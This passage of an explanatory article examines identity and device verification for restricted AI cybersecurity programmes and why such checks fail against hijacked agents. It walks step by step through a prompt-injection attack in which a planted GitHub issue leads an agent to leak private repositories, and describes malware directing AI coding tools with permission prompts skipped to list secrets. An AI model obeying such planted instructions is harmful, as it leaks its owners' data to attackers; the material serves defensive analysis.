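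People without approval can still use the general models for tasks such as reviewing and patching code. If a request looks too risky, the system may block it, slow it down or send it to a fallback model, or the main model may decline to help. Anthropic also uses a fallback, which is an access decision to "allow less". SecurityWeek reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, the model could search source code for flaws, but in Anthropic's own apps, requests to generate exploits went to the older Opus 4.8.

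### What OpenAI asks of an individual

An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan and must be at least 18. The rest of the application, as OpenAI describes it, goes like this:

1. The applicant turns on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary email recovery. It requires two secure ways to sign in, one of which must work across devices.
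2. At least one of the two must be a physical security key that qualifies for Daybreak.
3. The applicant saves recovery keys. OpenAI signs the account out on every device, and the applicant signs back in with a passkey or security key.
4. The applicant completes an identity check. It involves a government ID and other signals such as device health, as Biometric Update reported in July.
5. The applicant chooses which physical key or keys to use for Daybreak, and OpenAI decides whether to approve the account.

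Because the identity check comes after the login changes, a verified account never depends on a password.

OpenAI accepts a security key only if its exact model has a current certification from the FIDO Alliance, its private keys can't be exported, and it provides signed evidence of its model at registration. A passkey on a phone or computer, or in a password manager, doesn't meet these requirements, although the applicant can keep one as the second way to sign in. OpenAI also names two TrustKey models that it doesn't accept.

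This rule excludes some passkeys that nobody can copy, such as those in a laptop's TPM. OpenAI gives no reason, but many phones and password managers don't supply evidence that would let OpenAI check where a passkey is stored. A separate key also protects better if someone steals the laptop, unless the owner leaves the key plugged in. Yubico's pair of keys for members of the programme includes one small enough to stay in the laptop's USB port, so a thief could easily take the laptop and key together.

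OpenAI first set 1 September as the deadline for existing individual users to get a key, and later moved it to 1 October.

### When a key disappears or verification goes wrong

A user who removes their only qualifying key from the account or turns off Advanced Account Security can lose Daybreak approval, but they keep their ordinary account and chats. Adding a key isn't enough to restore approval. The user must also repeat the identity check, and OpenAI reviews the application again. This is inconvenient for honest users but makes sense, because otherwise an intruder in the account could replace the owner's key with their own and keep the owner's verified status.

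A user who has only lost a key can sign in with another registered key, or start recovery with a saved recovery key and wait 48 hours. Starting recovery doesn't by itself end their trusted access. If they have lost every way to sign in and every recovery key, they may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the setting.

OpenAI has also had to withdraw approvals because of its own mistake. After correcting what it calls a technical issue in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised, and asked those users to verify again and reapply under current rules. Its notice doesn't include the cause or the number of accounts, but some accounts had Blue access based on a check that OpenAI no longer relied on. A company can fix such an error only if it records which check each approval depended on and can cancel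 the affected approvals without disturbing the others.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic started with a much narrower group. In April 2026, *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 others also got access. Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. When it later widened the group, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that general release would need much stronger safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built.

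Other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which then had one level of access and covered the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic replaced it with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms as they stood at the start of December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
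|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit, but individual access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Login | Multi-factor | Phishing-resistant multi-factor | Phishing-resistant multi-factor, with single sign-on |
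| Devices | No stated requirement | Organisation-controlled | Organisation-controlled and managed, with malware protection |
| Staff | No stated requirement | Background checks | Background checks |

Red Team and Specialized Access also require accounts on the company's own domain and controls on outbound network traffic. Starting 15 December, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived API keys, which until then may last up to seven days.

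To get Red Team Access, an organisation also has to show that it does this kind of work. A security firm can use one recognised credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent piece of client evidence. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and says that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

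Evidence of past work is more useful here than a passport because it takes time and effort to build up and helps show whether the applicant does defensive work. But it favours established firms, and an organisation's record doesn't show what a given employee will do.

Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. If an organisation applies for a higher tier but so far qualifies only for a lower one, it gets the lower tier while the review continues.

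### Requirements the product enforces, and requirements on paper

Organisations meet many of Anthropic's requirements by declaring that they have background checks, outbound network controls and the right kinds of devices. The published terms do not require signed evidence from a laptop. A company could use the device certificates described earlier to prove that each request came from a laptop in its inventory, but no certificate could show that it had checked an employee's background.

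Anthropic's Console, where companies manage API access, enforces other requirements directly:

- **Users.** For the two higher tiers, every administrator counts towards the limit. If an organisation exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access under the programme until it is back within the limit.
- **Keys.** Until 15 December, a workspace with Defense Access works only with API keys that expire within seven days. For the two higher tiers, the organisation has to turn API keys off.
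- **Separation.** An administrator has to assign access to a particular workspace, which can't be the default one.

Organisations applying for the higher tiers declare that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but the Console then requires them to turn keys off. In practice this stricter rule applies, at least in the Console. It is also more reliable, because a key stops working even if nobody remembers to replace it.

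Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person who applies, but other employees don't apply separately. On the two higher tiers, an administrator may add only members of the team named in the application. An in-house team's application gives its name, lead and approximate headcount, along with evidence of its work and its organisation's security programme. Anthropic therefore has to trust the administrator to add the right people, although the Console can limit the number to 75. On a Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, whatever their job.

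OpenAI has also treated individuals and organisations differently. In May it required individuals to turn on Advanced Account Security to use its most capable cyber models, but let organisations declare that they already had phishing-resistant login. It has since become stricter with organisations, which can use GPT-6 Cyber only after OpenAI has verified that they have the required security setup.

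| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Government ID for individuals; organisations have a separate process | Government ID and possibly a selfie for individuals; for organisations, checks on the business and the applicant |
| Key | A physical key of a verified model for individuals | Multi-factor login, which the organisation declares; phishing-resistant for the higher tiers, and for Defense Access from 15 December |
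| Device | Health signals during an individual's identity check; approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber through the API | Organisation-controlled devices for the two higher tiers and managed ones for Specialized Access, all by declaration |
| Organisation | Required for Red | Required for Red Team and Specialized Access |
| Permitted use | Authorised internal security work | Internal security work; serving customers needs a separate approval |

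OpenAI has stricter login requirements for individuals than Anthropic, while Anthropic asks organisations for more detail about their staff and equipment. Neither programme verifies that the laptop used for a particular request is secure.

Both companies also restrict what customers can pass on, because a verified firm could otherwise resell its access to unverified people. Anthropic allows an approved firm to do security work for clients if the firm's own staff operate the model and clients receive only finished reports or code. OpenAI doesn't allow firms to use Daybreak in products or services for customers, and directs those with such plans to a separate partner programme.

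### Physical keys and unattended agents

A physical key is good evidence at login, but an agent that searches for vulnerabilities overnight can't touch one. OpenAI allows this kind of work, and developers can enable Daybreak in the command-line version of Codex with a setting designed for unattended sessions. As with the overnight job on slow queries, any evidence the key provides comes from the start of the session.

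API access is less directly tied to the physical key. A program identifies itself with an approved project's API key, which works for anyone who holds it. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks that the request comes from an approved network address. This stops a thief elsewhere from using a stolen key, but it doesn't stop malware inside the company's network. OpenAI is thus using network location as evidence years after Google stopped relying on it, though here it supplements a credential instead of replacing one.

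Anthropic is moving away from API keys altogether and recommends Workload Identity Federation, which replaces them with short-lived tokens backed by the platform that runs the program. If a company replaces its API key every seven days, a key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half more days on average, whereas a token might last an hour. The token also gives better evidence about which program is calling. But like an API key, it doesn't show who gave the program its instructions or whether that person is still present.

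Neither company lists a signed mandate among its requirements. A mandate could record that a verified person had authorised tests of certain systems until seven in the morning. This would fill much of this gap and give the AI company some evidence of what the person meant to attack. OpenAI instead advises customers to specify the permitted systems and actions and enforce those limits with permission profiles. It also encourages Codex users to turn on automatic review of actions that need elevated permissions.

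### When nationality decided access

For 18 days in June 2026, many users' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depended on their nationality. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. The order covered Anthropic's own employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had announced Fable 5 three days before the order, as a version of its Mythos models for wider use.

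Anthropic took both models down for everyone, saying the order had forced it to do so (Newsday, 2026). It probably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals. A passkey, a payment card and an attested laptop don't reveal citizenship. Even an ID check may not, since Anthropic accepts driver's licences, which many countries issue to residents who aren't citizens. To block only foreign nationals, the company would have needed proof of nationality from every user, including the great majority who do nothing related to cybersecurity.

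A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find and potentially exploit software flaws. Nationality is poor evidence of that danger, because the method would work just as well for an American criminal. It is somewhat more relevant to the other concern Sobhan reports, that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia could misuse the models. But the order treated an Anthropic engineer from an allied country the same as a foreign intelligence officer, who could get around it by recruiting or impersonating an American.

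The government lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 became available worldwide again, while Mythos 5 returned only to US-based organisations that the federal government had approved. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions.

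Location still affects access, but now it is mostly the organisation's location that matters. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an organisation's legal environment among the reasons for refusal, along with the risk that someone could divert the organisation's access or force it to share that access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These factors are more relevant to the actual danger than an employee's nationality, but they are harder to assess and leave more to Anthropic's judgement. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

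### Does verification reduce misuse?

Neither company has published a figure that would settle this. In OpenAI's test, approved users had 95.0% of their advanced requests completed, compared with 1.5% for unapproved users, so the restriction does withhold help from unapproved users who don't try to get around the safeguards. The test doesn't measure how many attackers obtain approval or get around the standard safeguards without it, as the Amazon researchers did with Fable 5.

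The most important missing figure is the share of attackers that vetting approves, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 20 of them want to attack somebody, and vetting approves 95% of the honest applicants and 10% of the attackers. About 9,480 honest people and two attackers get in. Without vetting, all 20 attackers would have access, so the check keeps out 90% of them but also turns away about 500 honest applicants. If vetting approves half of the attackers, ten get in. A company could measure the approval rate for attackers by paying testers to apply under false pretences. It would learn much less by comparing misuse reports from verified and ordinary accounts, because verified users do far more work that looks like an attack.

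Most public evidence about vetting comes from early participants. Helton, a security practitioner, joined Anthropic's programme in April 2026. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), Helton judged the vetting not very robust and found that approved users could still get help that the programme was meant to withhold. This is one person's experience, and it doesn't show whether the vetting would have stopped an impostor. The weak restrictions after approval are more worrying, because they would benefit any attacker who passed the vetting.

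When Helton joined the programme, it had one level of access. Offensive work now needs Red Team Access, which requires evidence of past work and has a limit on users. Anthropic has replaced a promise about API keys with a setting that it enforces, and OpenAI has added physical keys for individuals. These changes should make stolen accounts and invented firms less useful to attackers, but it is not known whether they have. Individuals can still get Defense Access without the track record that Red Team applicants need. Anthropic aims to decide those applications within two days, which helps defenders but leaves little time for a thorough investigation.

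Helton compares these programmes to the "know your customer" rules for banks, which also require a bank to learn a customer's normal activity and to watch riskier customers more closely. The comparison is good because knowing a user's identity is more useful when somebody is monitoring the account. If Anthropic sees a verified tester attacking a hospital, it can end the tester's access and knows whom to report. This is why it requires data retention for most members of the programme.

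The case for these programmes also depends on what defenders achieve with the models. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and reported them to Google. A security firm with early access told OpenAI that, in under a day, the model had finished work that earlier models hadn't managed in weeks. OpenAI published both accounts to promote the product, but they make it plausible that refusing access to genuine defenders does harm.

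Attackers may also turn to an unrestricted model. In February, OpenAI expected many capable models to become widely available soon, including open-weight ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer without an identity check. Verification is therefore most valuable while restricted models remain well ahead of freely available ones, and defenders have to use that time to find and patch flaws before attackers can exploit them with freely available models.

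## When the person and laptop pass every check and the request is still harmful

Suppose the coding agent asks the broker for every invoice from the past year. The developer logged in with a hardware key, the laptop passed attestation this morning, and the token names both the developer and the agent. The argument for allowing the request is short:

1. The operator is verified.
2. The device is sound.
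3. The agent acts for the operator.
4. Therefore the request is safe.

A request can be harmful even when every check on the person and laptop is correct. A correctly identified developer may plan to sell the customer list, or may request invoices without realising how much of the list they contain. A sound laptop runs the software it should, but the agent also reads support tickets, web pages and other people's code. No chip can detect whether a sentence in a support ticket is an instruction planted by an attacker.

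The third premise causes the most trouble because "acts for" can mean either that the agent uses the developer's authority or that it does what the developer wants. The conclusion depends on the second meaning, but a delegated token is good evidence only of the first.

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, trace this gap to the assumption, made in about sixty years of access-control design, that code the operator trusts has fixed the possible requests in advance. An agent chooses its requests while it works. In one of their examples, an agent can draft a report from approved records on the user's machine, or send the same records to an outside analysis service. Both plans produce the report the user asked for, but the second discloses the records to another company, and the user never sees the choice between them.

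The argument is valid only if the company also assumes that the operator means well and would want this particular request carried out if they understood its effects. None of the checks on the person or the laptop tests either assumption.

### Secrets that worked from other machines

Good device checks do stop some attacks. On 26 August 2025, attackers published the malicious versions of Nx mentioned earlier to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) traces the attack to Nx's build automation, which could be made to run text from the title of a proposed code change as a command. According to the Nx team's account, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the attackers used this flaw to steal the team's npm publishing token, then published malicious packages for four hours. The packages searched each victim's computer for GitHub and npm tokens, other login keys and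 cryptocurrency wallets, and uploaded what they found to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

The counts given earlier, 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, come from GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025). The second number is a count of the public repositories where GitGuardian found the secrets. Its summary calls these "developer systems", but a repository isn't quite the same as a machine, and Wiz also saw the malware running on automated build servers.

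About half of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked them. On 28 August, someone began using stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 5,500 repositories from over 400 users and organisations, while GitGuardian counted 10,767. GitGuardian thinks the attackers did this entirely through GitHub's programming interface, in which case they no longer needed access to anyone's laptop.

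Device binding would have stopped this second phase. If GitHub had required every request to carry a fresh signature from a key in the victim's laptop, the tokens would have been useless on the attackers' computers.

It would have done much less against the first phase, because the malware ran on the victims' own machines and uploaded from there. Wiz also found roughly 20,000 other leaked files, whose contents wouldn't be protected by binding a token to a chip. Ganesan rates the Nx attack as "blocked" under the Agent Authenticator, since there would be no credentials on the disk to steal. That seems right for GitHub and npm tokens, but too generous for wallets and private documents.

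The malware also tried to use the victims' AI coding tools. It started them with settings that skip permission prompts and told them to list files likely to contain secrets. GitGuardian found that the tools wrote the list on 95 of the 366 systems where the malware tried this. Some tools explicitly refused, and GitGuardian attributes the failures largely to refusals. Wiz, however, reports success in "hundreds of cases". Each tool was a genuine program on its owner's machine, so an identity check would have passed it.

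The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared on npm the following month, stole npm and GitHub tokens and used them to publish copies of itself in packages its victims maintained. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises* reports that the attackers also used GitHub's automation to send out secrets and made private repositories public. Ganesan cites an Elastic Security Labs report on a 2026 wave that hit more than 400 packages.

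The long-lived publishing tokens that Ganesan blames, which worked from any machine, are only part of the problem. A worm on a maintainer's laptop can publish from that laptop, where a device-bound token still works. Ganesan's other requirement, that a person approve each release, would stop the attack. Nx has since adopted manual approval and trusted publishing, in which npm accepts packages from a designated build process and the team keeps no publishing token. Trusted publishing alone might not be enough for Nx, because its attackers got in through the build automation.

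### An agent that used its owner's real authority

A 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs worked without stealing a credential. As Ganesan describes it, a malicious issue (a public bug report or request) in a public GitHub repository caused an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker opens an issue containing instructions for the agent. On a public repository, anyone can usually do this.
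2. The owner asks the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent reads the attacker's text and follows it into the owner's private repositories. Its token covers every repository that the owner can reach.
4. The agent puts what it found into a public pull request, where the attacker can read it.

GitHub receives valid requests throughout, from the agent the owner chose and the machine the owner uses. Storing the token's key in the laptop's chip would not stop the attack, because the agent would ask the chip to sign. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often criminals use it.

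Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone else tricks it into using that authority for them. When a document given to an agent includes the instruction "also copy Bob," Wei and Xiong describe it as data attempting to act as authority. Zhou and Zhang make a similar distinction. An agent may use facts from a retrieved document in its report, but reading the document doesn't make it a valid source of approval for a new recipient.

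Some attacks combine the two kinds of failure. In a 2026 case known as Comment and Control, which Ganesan also lists, a crafted pull-request title hijacked several coding agents on build servers and made them leak the repositories' secrets. Device binding would make such secrets less useful to a thief, but it would not prevent the hijacking.

### What a pass is worth against a hijacked agent

As the earlier Bayes calculation showed, evidence that appears equally often with good and bad requests doesn't help distinguish them. But a company faces both thieves and hijacked agents, and improving one check changes the mix of the two.

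This example uses invented numbers. Out of a million requests, thieves with stolen passwords send 1,000, hijacked agents on the developers' own laptops send 500, and the remaining 998,500 are harmless. Attestation passes 5% of the thieves' requests and 99% of the requests from developers' laptops, whether or not the agent is hijacked.

| | Before attestation | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves' requests | 1,000 | 50 |
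| Hijacked agents' requests | 500 | 495 |
| Harmful share of all requests | 0.15% | 0.055% |
| Hijacked share of harmful requests | 33% | 91% |
| Hijacked share of requests from developers' laptops | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The check is worth having because it removes nearly two thirds of the harmful requests. But the last row stays the same, because the 99% cancels out. Spending more on attestation could remove at most the 50 remaining thieves.

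The risk from hijacked requests depends on how often prompt injection works. In the 2026 tests by Du and colleagues described earlier, about one attack in six succeeded on the hardest benchmark even with their defence. The result doesn't transfer directly to a company's own agent, which may use another model and face other attacks. An attacker can also try more than once, and at that rate four independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that ignored an instruction once will probably ignore an exact copy, but an attacker can change the wording with almost no effort.

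Wei and Xiong cite recent work arguing that agents may always fall for some injections. They conclude that the defence belongs in the rules about what an agent may do, and can't rest on making the model harder to fool. That seems the safer assumption for irreversible actions, even if models improve a lot.

### Controls that bear on a hijacked agent

Narrow scope is the most dependable of these. If the owner in the GitHub demonstration had limited the agent to the public repository, the agent could still have read the malicious issue but would have had no private code to leak. Ganesan rates this attack as "contained" under a mandate that names specific repositories. The term fits because the agent could still damage the repository it was allowed to use.

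A limit also has to reach the service that enforces it. Wei and Xiong give the example of permission to send one summary to Alice. The agent's side turns this into a credential that permits sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid, so no component enforces the restriction to Alice even though each has checked something. Limits on separate agents can fail in a similar way. If a task calls for one purchase and two agents each have permission to make one, the user may end up with two purchases.

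Another approach is to track where data comes from and where it goes. Zhou and Zhang point out that a service can let an agent read a document without letting it transmit the document. For the invoice agent, the company could label customer records as private and have a gateway block them from any public destination. The block would apply regardless of what the agent had read or been told. ToolFence, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, checks where sensitive values in a tool call came from. Such a check could accept an email address from the staff directory and reject one found in a support ticket.

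These methods depend on accurate labels, and they can lose track of data when an agent passes it through a tool that the monitor doesn't cover. Wei and Xiong mapped 55 recent systems onto the five kinds of control in their model and found none that covered all five. They haven't yet measured how their model performs in operation.

Requiring approval for an exact action can also stop a hijacked agent if the approver reads the request. The experiments on approval fatigue suggest that it is far from certain they will.

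### Dishonest and substituted operators

The first premise can also fail in ways the checks don't detect. The person at the keyboard may not be the one who went through identity proofing, or may be the right person with bad intentions.

| Who is behind the request | What still passes | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A remote worker using a stolen identity, with the company laptop in an accomplice's home | Login, key touch, device attestation, local network address | Handing over the laptop in person after checking ID, and later comparing the worker's face with the one on file |
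| A remote worker whose accomplice lends their own identity | All of these, and identity proofing, even in person | Meeting the person who does the work, or finding remote-control equipment |
| The buyer or renter of a verified account | Identity proofing, and login if the seller supplies the key | A fresh face comparison, or a sudden change of device and working habits |
| An insider | Everything | A second approver, a cap on total records, or a comparison with assigned work |

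The best-documented cases of substitution involve North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. The employer posts a laptop to what it thinks is the worker's address. An accomplice there keeps it running in a "laptop farm", and the worker controls it from abroad. In July 2025, a US federal court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for her part in such a scheme. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, defrauded more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million, according to the US Justice Department. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from Chapman's home.

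Each of those laptops was a real company device in the expected country. It would have passed device attestation, and a hardware key check would also have succeeded if the accomplice touched the key on request. A posture report might reveal remote-control software, but the accomplice can avoid installing any by attaching a small device that captures the screen and imitates a keyboard. The laptop would register this device much like an ordinary monitor and keyboard.

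Chapman's scheme used stolen identities, so comparing the worker's face with a reliable portrait had some chance of exposing it, although a deepfake could defeat the comparison. The comparison doesn't help when the identity's real owner is willing to appear for the check. In November 2025, three American men pleaded guilty to letting overseas workers use their identities and hosting the workers' laptops. Two of them also took drug tests in the workers' place. An employer that insisted on checking identity in person would have met a real American with a genuine driver's licence.

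Rented accounts raise the same problem for AI companies. Somebody passes the identity check for a restricted model, then sells the account. If a password is enough to log in, the seller can sell it to 50 buyers. OpenAI's requirement for a physical key makes this harder, because the key can be in only one place. But the seller can keep the key, log in each morning and give the buyer remote control of the computer, as a laptop farm does. Checking that the key's model is genuine doesn't help, because the seller is using a genuine key. Limits on how much one account can do at least keep the seller from serving many buyers.

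An insider is the expected person on the expected laptop, so there is no substitution to detect. Suppose the developer on the billing team wants to take the customer list to a competitor. The developer asks the agent to "back up" the customer table, approves the export and touches the key. The evidence about the person and device is accurate, so stronger evidence would not prevent the theft. Requiring a second approver, as for a coerced operator, would force the developer to deceive or recruit a colleague. A cap on the number of records would reduce the loss without requiring anyone to guess the developer's motives.

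### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by way of one of its own AI tools. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, and AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarise the company's initial report:

- **June.** An engineer who worked on deploying the wallet systems, called Engineer A, clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
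- **September.** A fake recruiter interviewed Engineer B, who downloaded an "assignment" onto a work computer. It contained malware that Binance's security software failed to detect.
- **20 October.** The attackers used Engineer B's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise the computers of Engineer A and another wallet engineer, C. On A's machine they found a token that allowed them to deploy software.
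- **29 October.** They logged on to C's computer, used A's credentials to deploy their own software, and ran the script that began the theft. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent out 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP.

Engineer B was a real employee using a work computer, so evidence about the person and device could easily have looked normal on 20 October. The malware had got past the software that a posture report would rely on, so a report that accurately relayed that software's findings would still have been wrong.

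On 29 October the attackers used engineer A's credentials from another engineer's computer. Device binding detects this mismatch. If A's token had worked only with a key in A's computer, that step would have failed. This might not have saved Binance, because the attackers also controlled A's computer and could have tried again from there. A might have been using the computer at the time, which would have been a real obstacle, but a small one given the $6.3 billion at stake.

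Limits on the action look more promising. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, lists an "over-broad deployment permission" among the ordinary failures behind the theft. Requiring a second engineer on an uncompromised device to approve new software near the wallets could have stopped the script before it ran. A strict limit on transfers per minute could have reduced the loss regardless of who requested them.

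According to published accounts, the attackers used the AI tool to reach two computers. The accounts don't establish whether someone planted instructions for a model or used permissions that the tool already had, so this isn't a confirmed case of prompt injection. Segal considers the tool the only new element, and says of the other steps that "none of it required a model". The case does support the conclusion that an internal tool with access to many employees' machines can turn one compromised laptop into three, and that verifying the employee who opens the tool doesn't limit what it can reach.

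These findings come mostly from the victim and may change. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance has hired a security company to check them. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

### What the checks still achieve

Defenders of these checks can accept all of this and still argue that evidence about the person and laptop makes attacks more expensive, narrows the list of suspects and helps hold someone responsible afterwards. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

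The claim that these checks make attacks harder has good support where attackers depend on copied secrets. The second phase of the Nx attack needed tokens that worked on other machines, and binding them to devices would have forced the attackers to keep control of hundreds of machines. This is a deduction from how the attack worked, since nobody ran the same attack against bound tokens. Laptop farms offer some indirect support. Because employers required a local worker and a company laptop, the schemes needed accomplices in the United States, who take a share of the money and can go to prison.

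Higher costs may not deter someone who expects an enormous reward. Binance says it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026 before the October theft became public. If that theft was the one success in 58 attempts, the thieves took an average of about $109 million per attempt, or $60 million after subtracting the $2.85 billion that Binance got frozen. This estimate is crude because the attempts weren't all aimed at the wallets and some may have gone unnoticed. Still, few security checks could make an attempt cost that much. A hardware-bound key may well be enough to stop a thief who wants one company's invoices and has a far smaller budget.

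Attackers also choose the easiest route. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents over the internet, in which about 41% exposed tools without authentication. All 119 servers tested in the survey that used OAuth had at least one authentication flaw. A company that protects its database with attested laptops but connects the same agent to one of these servers has made only one route harder for an attacker.

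Device evidence reduces the number of suspects, but it identifies machines and keys more reliably than people. A perfect log of the final steps at Binance would have shown Engineer C's computer using the credentials of Engineer A, both of whom were victims, according to Binance. Investigators could still have used the log to decide which machines to examine first. According to Greig, the attackers had removed traces of the original compromise, so investigators need records that a compromised laptop can't erase.

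Accountability is the hardest of the three to establish. Chapman's conviction shows that it can work when an accomplice lives within a court's reach, but it does little against the worker abroad. When an agent is involved, an insider can falsely claim that a planted instruction caused the export, and an honest developer can get the blame for an export that a planted instruction did cause. A delegated token identifies the developer in both cases, so investigators need the developer's original instructions, the text that the agent read, and any approval of the exact action to tell them apart.

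Holding individuals responsible can even delay the discovery of an attack, because the developer is often the first person who could notice a problem with the laptop and may be afraid to report it. Segal points out that an employee who ran a fake recruiter's code on a company laptop must admit to job-hunting to report it. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but employees have the same incentive to stay quiet at any company whose staff might look for other work. Segal suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish people who come forward.

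## Privacy, exclusion and who controls the checks

Investigators can trace a theft more easily if services keep records of who used which laptop and agent. But those records also cover everyone who did nothing wrong, and a rule that demands them shuts out people who can't or won't supply the evidence. Verification can cost people four things:

- **Anonymity.** A service doesn't know who you are.
- **Freedom from linking.** Services can't tell that two visits or accounts belong to the same person.
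- **Access.** You can get in without a particular document or phone, or a face that software recognises.
- **Control over your own software.** You can choose and modify your operating system and browser and still get in.

People can lose one of these and keep the others. A website that recognises the same account every day can link a person's visits without learning their name. A bank that accepts only unmodified phones may learn nothing new about its customers, but they can no longer change the software on their phones. A hardware security key takes away very little of any of the four, though people have to buy it, because it gives each website a different cryptographic key and usually reveals only its model.

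### The case for checking people

Anthropic says that "being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it," and that it checks IDs to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policy and meet legal obligations.

EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that World, Sam Altman's identity company, expects agents to multiply while the number of humans stays finite. A shop that wants to sell one concert ticket per customer therefore needs a way to count people instead of agents.

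He, Shan and colleagues, who helped build a Chinese identity system for agents, make the legal argument in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026). They accept that monitoring, reputation and technical limits all help, but argue that someone defrauded by an agent needs a person or company to sue. They also point out that banks and other remote financial services already have to identify their customers almost everywhere.

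This is a good argument for having some way to trace a harmful action to a responsible person. It doesn't follow that every service an agent contacts should hold that person's name, since very few requests end in a lawsuit.

### What Anthropic collects and keeps

Anthropic's revised privacy policy for Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans took effect on 8 July 2026. Techzine reports that, depending on the verification method, Anthropic can store a scan of a government ID, a photo or video of the user, and a "facial geometry template", a numerical description of the face that some jurisdictions treat as biometric data.

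Persona, the contractor that runs the check, holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic says it doesn't copy those images to its own systems, but its staff can view the records through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic sets how long Persona may keep the records but doesn't state the period on its help page. It promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing, but will hand it over in response to valid legal process.

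The page is also not quite consistent about what the data is for. Near the top, Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is, but further down it allows Persona to use the data to get better at preventing fraud. This second purpose may be reasonable, since a firm that has seen a forgery should recognise it the next time.

It is also unclear how many people the checks affect. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, gives no figure but says that, according to Anthropic's spokesperson, the change applies to a small subset of users whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal. The help page describes wider use, including for access to certain capabilities and routine checks. Techzine guessed that Anthropic wanted to restore the models it had withdrawn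 under the June order on foreign nationals, but the government lifted that order eight days before the policy took effect.

SC Media reports that users have criticised Persona's data retention policies and its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. A shared investor isn't evidence that anyone has misused the data. Retention is the more serious concern, because users can't change their faces if the data is stolen, as they could a password.

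### Who gets shut out

Anthropic may ban a verified user who is under 18 or who created the account from an unsupported location. A 17-year-old can therefore pass the check with a passport and a selfie, then lose the account because the passport shows they are under 18.

Anthropic refuses temporary paper licences, which may be all someone has after theirs is stolen. It also refuses digital IDs, and its list of accepted documents covers only "most countries".

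Users need a phone or computer with a camera, and the selfie check has to work for them. He et al. note that face recognition is documented to fail more often for some demographic groups than for others.

**Plans and employers.** The July policy exempts business customers from ID checks. Organisations are also the only customers who can apply for the less restricted cybersecurity tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI. A freelancer may therefore face an ID check that an employee avoids, and still be unable to apply for the access that the employee's firm can request.

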